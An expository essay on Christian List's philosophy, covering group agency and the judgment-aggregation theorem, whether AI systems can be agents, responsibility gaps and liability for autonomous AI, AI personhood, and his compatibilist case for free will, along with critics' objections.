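# Christian List on group agency, free will and whether AI can be an agent

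## What List counts as an agent, from committees to AI systems

Christian List (born 1973) is a German philosopher and political scientist who works on collective decisions, agency and free will. He studied mathematics and philosophy at Oxford, stayed there for a doctorate on how groups turn many opinions into one decision, and then taught political science and philosophy at the London School of Economics. He now holds a chair in philosophy and decision theory at LMU Munich. His work on voting theory led him to questions about minds, and his account of group agents grew out of a theorem about committees.

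List argues that some organised groups, such as companies, courts and states, are agents in their own right and not just crowds of people who act. He also argues that free will is real even if physics is deterministic, and that an AI system could in principle be an agent with free will and responsibilities of its own. Many people find these claims odd at first. They all rest on his definition of an agent, which is less demanding than most people would expect.

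### Beliefs, goals and action

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, sets three conditions for being an intentional agent. The entity must have states that represent how its surroundings are, which function as beliefs, and states that represent how it would like them to be, which function as desires or goals. It must also be able to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals, guided by its beliefs. In List's example, a person goes to the kitchen to get tea because they believe there is some there and want it.

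Human beings also have brains, emotions and the ability to reason about right and wrong, but the minimal definition of an agent requires none of these. The definition is functionalist, which means that a system counts as an agent because of how it works, whatever it is made of. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) accepts that even a thermostat might qualify in a very basic sense, since it registers the actual temperature, has a target temperature and switches the heating accordingly. He says that calling it an agent adds little, because the mechanism explains its behaviour more simply.

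So the conditions are easy to meet. To count a company or an AI system as an agent, List also needs some reason to think that describing its beliefs and goals explains something that describing its parts leaves out, and he found such a reason in the case of committees.

### A committee that contradicts itself

List's *The theory of judgment aggregation* (2009) describes a cabinet of three ministers, A, B and C, who must judge three linked propositions. The same pattern of votes is central to *Group Agency* (2011), which List wrote with the philosopher Philip Pettit.

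| | p: we can afford a budget deficit | if p then q | q: we should spend more on health care |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each minister's views are consistent. "If p then q" is the logician's conditional, which is false only when p is true and q is false, so B, who accepts p but rejects q, has to reject it, and C, who rejects p, is free to accept it. The cabinet as a whole is inconsistent because it accepts p and the conditional but rejects q. This can happen because the majorities consist of different people. A and B accept p, A and C accept the conditional, and only A accepts both.

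Legal scholars noticed a version of this first. In 1986, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described a court whose three judges must decide whether a defendant had a contractual duty, whether he breached it, and so whether he is liable. He is found not liable if the judges vote directly on liability, but liable if they vote separately on duty and breach.

One might hope that a cleverer voting rule would help. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that no rule does, as long as it meets conditions that look like plain fairness:

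- Universal domain: the rule copes with every combination of views the members might hold, provided each member's own views are rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on the members' verdicts on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

No rule can meet all of these and always give the group a rational set of judgments. A rational set here is complete (it has a verdict on each proposition or its negation), consistent, and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). The result holds whenever the group must judge two separate propositions and a compound of them, such as "p and q" or "if p then q".

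For a group of three, the table above is already a proof. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts, and that the same number gives the same verdict on every proposition. When two members accept p, one accepts its negation, and the group must accept exactly one of the two. So either two supporters are enough for acceptance and one is not, or the reverse. In the first case, the cabinet reaches the contradiction in the bottom row. In the second, it rejects p and the conditional but accepts q, which is also a contradiction, because rejecting the conditional means holding that p is true and q is false. Groups with an even number of members fail because of ties. List's own general proof covers the rest.

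A group must therefore relax at least one of the conditions, and List and Pettit considered the options. It can hope that its members' views line up along a single left-to-right spectrum, in which case majority voting works. It can drop anonymity and let one person decide, which Marc Pauly and Martin van Hees later proved is the only possibility if the other conditions are kept. Or it can drop systematicity, which List and Pettit thought the most debatable condition, and treat some propositions as prior to others. A cabinet that does this votes on p and on "if p then q", takes no vote on q, and accepts whatever follows. It then supports more health spending, although A is the only minister who favours it.

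In their starker workplace example, three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a guard against electrocution. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss is bearable, but each doubts a different one of these premises. All three therefore reject the sacrifice. But each premise has two supporters, so if the company votes on the premises, it accepts the sacrifice and holds a view that none of its members hold.

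The group still depends on its members, and List's *Group agency and social ontology* describes the foundations of group agency as "individualistic". Given the group's procedure, the group's attitudes cannot differ unless some of the members' attitudes differ too. Philosophers express this by saying that the group's attitudes supervene on the members' attitudes. But the members' attitudes on a single issue don't settle the group's attitude on that issue. Suppose that C changes sides on both premises, now accepting p and rejecting the conditional, but still rejects q. The members' opinions on q remain one for and two against. Yet the cabinet switches from accepting q to rejecting it, because it now accepts p and rejects "if p then q", and these entail that q is false. To know what the cabinet thinks about health spending, we therefore have to know what the ministers think about other issues.

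### Real agents or useful fictions

The theorem blocks a quick reduction of the group's views to the members' views. It does not show that a company is an agent. For that List has a separate argument, with two premises and a deliberately cautious conclusion:

- Premise 1: we cannot make sense of what certain organised collectives do unless we ascribe intentional agency to them.
- Premise 2: if we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have provisional grounds for thinking that it has the property.
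- Conclusion: we have provisional grounds for thinking that these collectives really are intentional agents.

The reasoning comes from the philosophy of science. Physicists cannot explain certain phenomena without electromagnetic fields, which gives them a reason to believe the fields exist. They would lose that reason if a better theory did not need the fields. Premise 1 is partly an empirical claim about the social sciences. List points to economists, who apply rational-actor models to firms, and to scholars of international relations, who model the Cold War as a game between two strategic players. He remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the textbook picture of a self-interested maximiser better than any human does. The argument covers only groups whose behaviour cannot be explained without modelling them as agents. This excludes pedestrians who happen to share a street. It also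 excludes workers on strike, because their individual goals explain what they do.

A fictionalist accepts models that treat groups as agents but denies that groups really are agents. In a 2014 article Pettit distinguished several forms of this view, which Lars Moen, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, reviews before siding with the fictionalists. Some people treat talk of what a company wants as shorthand for what its members want. Thomas Hobbes held that a group speaks only through an authorised voice, which might be a ruler's or a majority's. Others model states as agents because it is convenient, while believing that only individuals act. Pettit uses the voting table to argue against both Hobbes and the shorthand view. It shows that majority votes can contradict each other, and that a group that resolves the contradiction no longer follows the majority on every point. He replies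 to those who model states as agents for convenience that if treating a group as having beliefs and goals reliably predicts what it does, its agency is not fictional.

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts the theorem but denies that it shows the group has a mind. He appeals to parsimony, the principle that we should ascribe no more mentality to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. He thinks the strategic behaviour of individuals explains what the group does. Whoever sets the agenda can get q rejected by putting only q to the vote, or accepted by putting the premises to the vote. Ordinary voters have power too. If B cares mostly about keeping health spending down, B can vote against p while believing it, so that the cabinet no longer accepts q. Moen cites theorems, one of them by List and Franz Dietrich, which show that practically every non-dictatorial procedure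 is open to such manipulation. List and Pettit compare members to neurons, since nobody understands a person by tracking single brain cells. Moen replies that neurons, unlike members, do not act strategically.

His best example is a cabinet in which all three ministers believe p, and p is true. B and C want above all to stop q, so both vote against p, and the cabinet officially rejects something that every minister knows. Someone who regards the cabinet as a single agent tracking the truth will find this baffling, and someone who looks at B and C will not. (Moen has B and C reject the conditional as well, which on the logician's reading of "if" contradicts their vote against p. They could accept it and still block q, so the example survives.)

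This is a good objection, but it proves less than Moen wants. A procedure is manipulable if somebody could gain, in some situation, by misreporting a view. That does not mean somebody steers every result, and a false vote is risky for a member who cannot guess the other votes. Moen also tends to infer the members' preferences from the outcome, which explains little because the inference would fit either outcome. On this reasoning, B and C must have cared more about the premises if the cabinet accepts q, and more about q if the cabinet rejects it.

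Moen explains how a group comes to its view, but social scientists mostly want to know what the group will do next. A competitor trying to predict a company's prices needs to know the company's goals, not which director cast a false vote. List agrees that someone must eventually open the "black box" and find the internal mechanisms, but he does not think that doing so makes the agent vanish. Moen can answer that this only shows group agency to be convenient, and in a companion paper Moen disputes even that it helps with prediction and explanation. The disagreement is therefore about whether "indispensable" means indispensable to science as people can actually practise it, or indispensable in principle, even to someone with unlimited information about every member. List's appeal to working social science supports only the practical reading. On that reading his argument seems to succeed, although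 group-level explanations fail in cases of false voting like those Moen describes.

### From social to electronic hardware

Pettit's reply to the modellers relies on the American philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Taking this stance towards a thing means treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, and predicting its behaviour on that basis. This works for a person or a complex animal but fails for a volcano, which physical laws predict better. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way.

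List rejects the last step. He thinks an agent is something that meets the three conditions, and our success in interpreting it as an agent is good evidence that it meets them. For Dennett, being an agent consists in that success. List is therefore more of a realist than Dennett, so he cannot use Pettit's reply unchanged and has to treat predictive success as evidence of states that are really there. But his view allows observers to be wrong about whether something is an agent. A drone controlled by a distant pilot may look from the ground as if it has its own goals. On List's account, an observer who credits the drone with those goals has made an ordinary factual mistake, because the goals are the pilot's.

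The same holds for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine passes if an observer cannot tell its answers from a person's. List suggests that one could devise a version for self-driving cars, testing whether the car handles complex traffic as a human driver would. He expects systems that do well in such games to be interpretable as agents, and systems that are interpretable as agents to do well in the games. His case for AI agency does not depend on whether his realism or Dennett's view is right, since sophisticated AI systems and well-organised groups pass the tests for agency under both.

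If agency depends on how a system works, systems made of different materials can have it. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. List distinguishes biological hardware, as in humans and other animals, electronic hardware, as in robots and AI systems, and social hardware, as in companies and courts. The computer scientist Rohit Parikh had used the phrase "social software" for procedures such as voting systems, which can be seen as computations that people carry out. List adds that a group agent is an AI system whose hardware is social. The cabinet's premise-based rule is a small program in this sense. It collects inputs from several sources, checks them against one another and returns a consistent output. An AI system that combines data from many sensors faces a similar problem of staying coherent as a whole.

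List acknowledges a difference between groups and machines. People make up a group agent, so its attitudes supervene on theirs, and he needed the impossibility theorem to show that this does not amount to reduction. People cause an AI system to exist but are not parts of it, so its attitudes do not supervene on its designers' attitudes and the question of reduction does not arise. Moen's objection mostly does not apply to AI systems either, because circuits do not scheme any more than neurons do. Someone could accept his whole case against companies and still think that a robot is an agent. The objection would return for a system assembled from many AI agents, each with its own goals. If Moen were right, List would also lose his precedent, because he could no longer say that artificial agents have existed for as long as courts and trading companies have.

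List sets aside machines that are not agents in any interesting way, such as robotic floor cleaners and pre-programmed factory robots, and he thinks some of the weaker systems are better seen as advanced tools. In 2021 he had in mind driverless cars, autonomous drones and financial trading systems. Whether language models have beliefs is a separate dispute. Intentional agency is not enough for responsibility, which also requires the ability to judge one's options as right or wrong.

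### Agency without experience

Being an agent is also not enough for an inner life. List follows the philosopher David Chalmers in separating two things that people call consciousness. Awareness is having information, attending to it, and being able to report and use it. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, which an entity has if there is something it is like to be that entity, in Thomas Nagel's phrase. List thinks groups can literally have awareness. An investigator can ask which facts the FBI was aware of, and a university on vacation, with its offices shut and its email on automatic reply, is in a sense asleep, though a sudden scandal would wake it.

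The definition of agency mentions only functions, not experience. Researchers can establish from the outside that a system represents its surroundings, has goals and acts on them, but this does not logically imply that the system feels anything. List uses Chalmers's thought experiment of the zombie, a being that functions exactly as a human does but experiences nothing. Zombies may not exist, but the idea contains no contradiction, and that is enough to show that facts about experience go beyond facts about function.

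Inferring experience from agency requires what List calls a bridge principle, a general claim about which functional or physical properties go with experience. The simplest would be that every intentional agent is conscious. This would make simple robots conscious, and thermostats too if they count as agents, but List sees no evidence that either is. Requiring a certain level of complexity avoids some of these results, but he finds any threshold arbitrary, and one set at human abilities such as language would imply that dogs and bats have no experience. List also rejects making experience part of the definition of agency, which he thinks would settle the question without teaching us anything and leave scientists with a less useful concept.

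The principle List finds most promising, though he calls it controversial, comes from the integrated information theory of neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators. It ties the degree of experience to how far a physical system integrates information. List tentatively concludes that group agents have no experience, and so disagrees with Eric Schwitzgebel, who has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. *What it might be like to be a group agent* argues that List rejects group experience too quickly, because groups could in principle integrate information to the required degree. That may be so, and List's conclusion about groups is only as strong as the theory behind it, but the distinction between agency and experience does not depend on that theory.

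List applied the same test to machines in 2021. He argued that conventional computers lack the dense internal feedback found in the mammalian cortex, so the AI systems that run on them probably have no experiences, however capable they are as agents. A machine whose hardware copies the structure of a brain might have experiences, but they would come from its physical organisation, and its beliefs and goals would not be evidence of them.

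## Who answers for what an AI system does, and what rights it could have

Intentional agents can do harm, and when the agent is a company or a machine it can be hard to find a person who should answer for it. Philosophers call this shortfall a responsibility gap. List uses a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, on which a gap occurs when three things are true:

- A "merely minimal agent" does something. Such an agent can act, but people do not treat it as a bearer of responsibility.
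- No one else is fully responsible for what it did.
- A normal human being who did the same thing would have been responsible.

### From a ferry company to a self-driving car

Pettit's example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a car ferry that sank in 1987 on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, killing almost two hundred people. List (2019) recounts in *Group Responsibility* that an inquiry found the operator, Townsend Thoresen, extremely sloppy, with very bad safety standards. Yet nobody bore legal responsibility to a degree that seemed to match the deaths. Prosecution depended on finding a liable individual, so sloppiness throughout the organisation made little difference.

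This fits Himmelreich's definition. The company acted, the blame on individuals did not fully account for what it did, and a single person who ran a ferry that carelessly would have been responsible. Holding the company itself responsible might have closed the gap, since a court can fine a company and a regulator can withdraw its permission to operate.

List calls it a non sequitur to conclude that companies must be responsible because otherwise nobody would be. People may get hurt in a freak stampede in a town centre even though no pedestrian, police officer or official did anything wrong, and it would be silly to blame the crowd. Someone who thinks only individuals can be responsible may say the ferry disaster was like that. To answer them, List has to show that a company, unlike a crowd, can bear responsibility.

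He expects AI systems to produce gaps too. Suppose a self-driving car kills a cyclist with a manoeuvre that would be reckless in a human driver, although its designers, owner and regulators all took proper care. The car did it, no human is fully responsible, and a human driver would have been. (If the car drove as well as any careful person could and still hit the cyclist, a human driver would not have been to blame either, and there is no gap.)

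Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that makers of learning machines cannot be responsible for behaviour they cannot predict. List does not think unpredictability alone excuses them, and it is hard to see why it should, since a firm that sells a machine it cannot predict knowingly takes a risk. He claims only that responsibility gaps are possible. Some philosophers reject even this, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that autonomous AI causes no such gap.

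### Why designers do not answer for everything

Humans design, build, own and operate AI systems, so one might think that humans must be responsible for whatever these systems do. List replies with an analogy. Parents play a large part in making their children who they are, but we do not normally hold them responsible for what their adult children do. Having a place in an agent's causal history is not enough. He thinks people answer for an AI system's actions only to the extent that they played one of these roles:

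- Enacting: they knowingly and willingly operated the system, without coercion.
- Authorising: they owned it, provided it or approved it as regulators.
- Designing: they created or manufactured it, wrote its software or made the policy behind it.

Managers, directors and founders play the same roles in a company. Each role carries duties, such as testing a system before release, and may make the person who holds it partly responsible for an accident. But these shares of responsibility may not add up to what we would assign to a human who had done the same thing.

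List concedes that he has no impossibility theorem for AI like the one for groups. He does not think this weakens his case, because designers cause but do not constitute an AI system's attitudes, so there is no reduction to rule out.

That seems right about attitudes, but people are often responsible for things they merely cause, as an engineer is for a badly designed bridge. The analogy with parents is also weaker than it looks, because AI developers can specify a system's goals, test it before release and sell copies of it, none of which parents can do with a child. List accepts that humans bear more responsibility in some cases than in others. His argument therefore shows that human responsibility could fall short, but not how often it does.

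### What a responsible machine would need

Before anyone can assign responsibility to the system itself, it has to be "fit to be held responsible", a phrase List borrows from Pettit. He proposes three conditions, which he treats as necessary and jointly sufficient:

- Moral agency: the entity can judge its options as right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make such judgements, or reasonable access to it.
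- Control: it has the control required to choose between its options. This is where free will comes in as a precondition of responsibility.

A dog fails the first condition. A person whose captors keep all relevant information from them fails the second, and someone acting under compulsion fails the third. List thinks some companies meet all three. They have compliance departments and ethics committees, and they are what Pettit calls "conversable", meaning that outsiders can challenge their conduct with moral reasons and get reasons in reply. List thinks it doesn't matter how an entity comes to respond to reasons, as long as it does. This is his answer to the objection that a company borrows the ability from the people in it, while an AI system has nobody to borrow it from. In 2021 he did not claim that any AI system was truly conversable. Chatbots can now discuss ethics at length, but this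 is weak evidence that they act on their moral judgements, which List's condition also requires.

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who writes on military robots, raises a different worry. He argues that holding someone responsible makes sense only if we could punish them, and that a robot cannot suffer. If this objection were decisive, it would also rule out holding companies responsible. List's sanctions for companies target their assets and permission to operate, and he wants AI systems to have financial backing so that they can be sanctioned too.

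List describes two ways engineers could build moral agency. They can write moral constraints into the system, which makes it easier to check in advance that it will comply, but nobody has managed to turn morality into a complete set of rules. Or they can train the system on many examples of good decisions, such as thousands of traffic situations paired with the right response. Training may come closer to human judgement but is harder to verify. He also mentions a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would record a robot's sensor data and internal states so that investigators could reconstruct its decisions after an accident.

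Based on these conditions, List argues that regulators should license autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility or its legal representatives take on that responsibility in full. Assets, guarantees or insurance may be needed to cover fines and compensation. Society decides which settings count as high-stakes. The rule is meant to stop people from handing risky decisions to a machine and then blaming the algorithm.

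Where an AI system cannot be a moral agent, List suggests strict liability, which already exists in the food industry. Owners or operators would pay for any harm the system did, even if nobody could show fault, negligence or intention. He also acknowledges a narrower option, raised by a referee, but does not develop it. The law of negligence judges conduct by an objective standard, so even if the system did not understand morality, its owner could be liable when it acted unreasonably on the owner's behalf, much as an employer is liable for an employee.

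### Da Silva on useful machines and blameless owners

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability* (2022), the legal scholar Michael Da Silva argues against both ways of getting a licence. Moral AI may prove technically infeasible, and waiting for it could do great harm. Even the much narrower fix of training medical systems on data corrected for bias has still produced systematically biased results. The best healthcare systems injure and misdiagnose many patients. An AI system that diagnoses better than doctors could spare some of them without being a moral agent, and regulators could monitor it and withdraw it if it became dangerous.

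Strict liability, in Da Silva's view, creates too much responsibility. A gap exists because nobody is fully responsible. If the law then picks someone to bear the whole burden, it departs from the accurate allocation of responsibility that motivated List in the first place. Da Silva thinks this especially unfair in high-stakes settings, because familiar strict-liability cases involve nothing as destructive as a mistaken military strike. (Nuclear power is a counterexample, since international conventions make plant operators liable for accidents without proof of fault, though often only up to a limit.)

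It is also unclear who should pay. A medical system that keeps learning after its sale moves beyond its programmers' supervision, and the hospital that bought it may not notice every change. Nobody controls the system or has agreed to answer for it the way directors control a company and agree to answer for it. Da Silva says that if the developing company takes the liability, that is ordinary corporate responsibility and no special rule for AI is needed. If the aim is to help victims, a no-fault insurance scheme could compensate them without making anyone liable.

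List does not appear to have published a reply, but his 2021 paper contains part of one. His rule permits amoral AI, such as a hospital's diagnostic system, if someone accepts liability for it, so it blocks a useful machine only when nobody will. It also doesn't force liability on anyone, since an owner or operator who applies for a licence knows the terms and can buy insurance. Da Silva anticipates this answer and says that List must still identify someone who could justifiably accept the role. The operator who chooses to use the system and profits from it seems a reasonable candidate. If that turns out to be ordinary corporate responsibility, List's rule is somewhat less novel, but he can still keep it.

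Insurance is a harder case for List. He already includes it among the ways to back up liability, but a pure no-fault fund has no responsible representative, so his rule as written would forbid an AI system covered only by such a fund. That seems too strict in medicine. A fund gives developers little reason to improve their products unless premiums track safety, and it leaves no one who must justify what happened, but regulators could deal with both problems separately.

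Da Silva is also right that the fallback achieves less than List's wording suggests. List writes of a full transfer of *responsibility*, but a licence can transfer only the duty to pay. An operator who took every precaution does not become blameworthy by accepting a licence. Strict liability compensates the cyclist's family but does not close the gap in moral responsibility. The referee's narrower option seems fairer to operators, since they would pay only when the machine did something unreasonable.

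### Can a designed agent be responsible?

List assumes that a machine with the right capacities would be responsible. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, philosophers at the University of Helsinki, disagree. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they grant for the sake of argument that engineers could give a robot every capacity that moral agency requires, but argue that it would still lack the necessary autonomy because of how it got those capacities. The argument is clever because roboticists can't answer it in their usual way, by promising to build whatever is missing into the next model.

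The argument relies on a thought experiment by the American philosopher Alfred Mele, which they retell in their earlier *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016). Ann is a philosopher who loves her work and does it twelve hours a day. Her colleague Beth has decided, after years of reflection, that other things matter more. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed until her values match Ann's. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it, and endorses her new life when she reflects on it. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are alike in every relevant way, so autonomy must depend partly on a person's history.

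Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot resembles Beth. Its designers have to give it some goal, such as a reward function to maximise, or it would do nothing. It cannot get rid of this goal, even by learning, because the goal steers the learning. They accept that genes and upbringing shape humans too, but argue that the kind of shaping matters. A soldier's son may grow up with his father's values and become a mercenary, then later reject those values and become a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could do the same.

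List cites Hakli and Mäkelä's view as contrary to his own but does not argue against it. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024) he rejects the demand that free agents control everything that formed their character, because no human could meet it. This does not fully answer Hakli and Mäkelä, who object only to some ways of forming a character. But they also say that the source of a compelled goal need not be an agent, which creates a problem for their view. Evolution gave people an aversion to pain and a need for company that most of them could never shed. If unchosen, permanent goals rule out responsibility whatever their source, humans may not be responsible either.

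Beth also differs from a new robot because the dean destroyed values she already had. This difference isn't decisive, since Mele's own account allows that an agent could have compelled values from the moment of its creation. But in *Moral Responsibility*, Mele discusses whether responsible agents need the right kind of history or only need to lack the wrong kind. If they only need to lack the wrong kind, a robot is not disqualified just for being new, and we would have to ask how it was made and whether it can revise its values. So the argument counts against the responsibility of a machine that can never question its goals, though such a machine would arguably fail List's moral agency condition anyway. The argument does not show that being designed rules out responsibility.

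Hakli and Mäkelä make a related argument that ultimate responsibility for what a company does lies with its members. The members create the group for their own purposes and choose how it makes decisions, and they design it so that its views can differ from theirs. The group acts only through members who control their own contributions. The argument works best for a small group whose members know what they have set up. It fits the ferry company badly, because nobody designed the sloppiness and no member controlled how the separate failures combined.

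### Rights that serve other people

If a company or a machine can have duties, it may seem to deserve rights as well. List thinks much of the controversy here comes from conflating different ideas. A right in the thin sense is only a permission or power, such as the power to make contracts, and an entity can have one for different reasons. Humans have human rights because they matter in themselves, whereas a university has the right to own buildings and employ staff because universities are useful. List calls rights of the second kind derivative. Legal personhood is similarly a package of legal powers and duties that implies nothing about moral worth.

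List proposes that AI systems, like companies, may receive derivative rights and legal personhood when this promotes the interests of those who matter in themselves, chiefly humans and perhaps other animals. Whether a trading system may enter a valid contract, or a medical system may prescribe drugs, is then a practical question. The legal scholar Lawrence Solum gave an early example in 1992, when he wrote that free speech for AI systems would be easy to justify if it led to more useful information for humans. List suspects that personhood is not worth granting while systems have only limited autonomy, but that this could change.

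Critics such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey suspect that manufacturers want legal personhood for robots to escape blame. List answers that directors and managers remain responsible for their part in what a company does, and that the same would hold for people who build and run AI systems. The corporate precedent is less reassuring than he suggests, because limited liability protects shareholders from a company's debts. An AI system with legal personhood but no assets could protect its maker in the same way, so List's demand for assets or insurance is essential.

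Like List, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as something societies confer to solve practical problems. It suggests giving an AI system only the rights and responsibilities that are useful. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think courts can do without AI personhood by treating an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and keeping humans responsible. If that works, List's test gives little reason to create AI persons, since the benefits would be available without them.

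The law in late 2026 is closer to List's fallback than to his more ambitious suggestions. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to explore making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. The Commission never proposed this, and in 2020 the Parliament itself called legal personality for AI unnecessary. The EU relies on product liability instead. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault for defective products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. This is narrower than List's strict liability, because the victim must still show a defect. In the United States, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*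 (2026), and *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* adds Tennessee. The motives include religious belief, child safety and a wish to keep humans accountable. List's test may well support refusing personhood for now, but it would let the answer change as the systems do. A bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, would also declare AI systems nonsentient, but List considers sentience an empirical question.

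### What it takes to matter in itself

List uses sentience, rather than agency, to explain why humans have more than derivative rights. If moral status came from the abilities that make someone an agent, a company or robot with human-level abilities would have the same moral status as a human. List wants to avoid this conclusion without reserving moral status for the human species, which he thinks would be arbitrary and would leave out the great apes. He proposes that an entity can matter in itself only if it has phenomenal consciousness or at least the potential for it. Babies, coma patients who may recover, cats and bats all meet this condition, though meeting it may not be enough for moral status.

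List accepts the strange consequence that a company or an unconscious robot could be a moral agent without mattering in itself, unlike every moral agent we knew of until now. It could do wrong, and we could rightly demand that it justify itself, but shutting it down would wrong only the people who depended on it.

If anyone built the brain-like machines that List thinks might have experiences, those machines would be candidates for rights of their own, and we would have to ask whether creating them is permissible. In 2021 he called this scenario very hypothetical and excluded the AI systems of the time because of their hardware. That exclusion is in tension with his advice to err on the side of inclusiveness when deciding which entities are candidates for moral status, because it depends on a contested theory of consciousness. Someone who follows that advice might count an advanced AI system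 as a candidate until the science is more settled.

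## List's case for free will in a physical world

List thinks that responsibility requires control and that control requires free will. Many sceptics argue that nobody has free will, because human bodies obey the laws of physics like everything else and so nobody really chooses anything. List answered them in his book *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019), which he summarises in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*.

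List defines free will, roughly, as an agent's capacity to choose and control its own actions. He says it has three requirements, and sceptics have disputed all of them.

| Requirement | The sceptic's challenge | Associated with |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional agency | Brain science will replace talk of beliefs and goals | Patricia and Paul Churchland |
| Alternative possibilities | If physics is deterministic, the past allows only one future | Peter van Inwagen |
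| Causal control by one's intentions | Brain states do all the causing | Jaegwon Kim, Benjamin Libet |

Many defenders of free will weaken one of the requirements. List keeps all three and says that the sceptics are looking for free will at the wrong level of description. Unemployment doesn't appear in quantum mechanics either, but it is still real.

List answers the first challenge with the indispensability argument he also uses for groups. Suppose a passenger asks one taxi driver for Victoria Station and, the next day, another for King's Cross, and arrives both times. It would be extremely hard to say in purely physical terms what the two journeys have in common, but it is easy once we assume that each driver understood the request and had a reason to comply. Most of the debate is about the other two requirements.

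### One physical future, two possible choices

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. Nobody knows whether it is true. Quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations, and physicists have yet to reconcile it with general relativity. In *Agential possibilities* (2023), List adds that randomness in the brain would not help free will much, since a random event that tips someone towards coffee gives them no control over what they drink. So he assumes for the sake of argument that physics is deterministic.

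Suppose someone at breakfast is deciding between tea and coffee. A microstate is a physical description of the situation down to the last particle. In this example, two microstates are possible, x1 and x2, and by strict law x1 leads to y1 and x2 leads to y2.

| | At first | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One physical history | x1 | y1 |
| The other physical history | x2 | y2 |
| The same histories at the level of the agent | deciding | takes tea (y1) or takes coffee (y2) |

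Each microstate has exactly one future, but psychology describes people more coarsely than physics does. If microstates x1 and x2 differ only in the positions of a few particles, and not in anything the person believes, wants or feels, they correspond to the same agent-level state, "deciding". That state has two possible futures, one from x1 and one from x2. This breaks no law of physics, and the facts about the agent still supervene on the physical facts.

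List gives a formal version in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, which he drafted in 2011 and published in 2014. A history is a sequence of states over time. A level of description is deterministic if any two possible histories that match up to some moment also match from then on. The two physical histories meet this condition because they differ from the start. At the level of the agent, one becomes deciding and then tea, and the other becomes deciding and then coffee. These match at first and then diverge, so that level is indeterministic.

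List therefore defines an agent as able to do otherwise at a given time if some possible agent-level history matches the actual one up to that time and then continues with a different action. In this sense, the person who took tea could have taken coffee.

Compatibilists, who think free will is compatible with determinism, have usually taken other routes. Some say that free will doesn't require alternatives, only that people stand behind what they do. Their favourite example is Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" and was plainly taking responsibility. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by betraying his convictions. Other compatibilists say that "she could have done otherwise" means only that she would have succeeded if she had tried. List objects that someone with an obsession so deep that they could never even try to do anything else would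 pass this test. He calls his own view "compatibilist libertarianism". (Libertarians about free will, who need not be libertarians in politics, hold that it requires a genuinely open future.)

List told the science writer John Horgan in *Free Will Is Real* that strict determinism in psychology would be evidence against free will. Psychology would be strictly deterministic if a person's full psychological state and situation always allowed only one action. List thinks this unlikely, because genes, upbringing and social background explain only part of the variation in how people behave. The unexplained variation is weak evidence, though, since psychologists may be measuring too few things too crudely. For example, if people in x1 always turned out to have a faint craving for tea, x1 and x2 would no longer be the same agent-level state, and the fork would disappear. Nobody knows how many forks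 would remain if psychology described people as finely as it could.

### Is the openness only ignorance?

The model is mathematically sound. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, accept that it is consistent but argue that it is philosophically inadequate. The most common objection is that the fork between possible futures exists only for people who don't know the microstate.

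The American biologist Jerry Coyne gave a popular version of this objection in *Once more* (2019), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True. Coyne points out that a person about to choose is in only one physical state. If that state is x1, they will take tea. His main point holds even though he gets some of List's view wrong. He calls it dualist, although List holds that everything about the agent supervenes on the physical. He also takes List to be describing different pasts that produce an identical configuration of the universe, whereas x1 and x2 are different configurations.

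The philosopher Alexander Gebharter makes the same point more carefully in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?* (2020), using probabilities. In one example, three possible microstates have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The second and third count as the same agent-level state but lead to different agent-level states later. An agent in that shared state therefore has a 37.5 per cent chance of one future (0.3 divided by 0.8) and a 62.5 per cent chance of the other, and the agent-level histories branch as List says. But the world is in just one microstate. If that microstate has a probability of 1 and the others 0, only one history is possible. Gebharter concludes that probabilities between 0 and 1 could only represent what the agent doesn't know, which might explain why people feel free but would not make them free.

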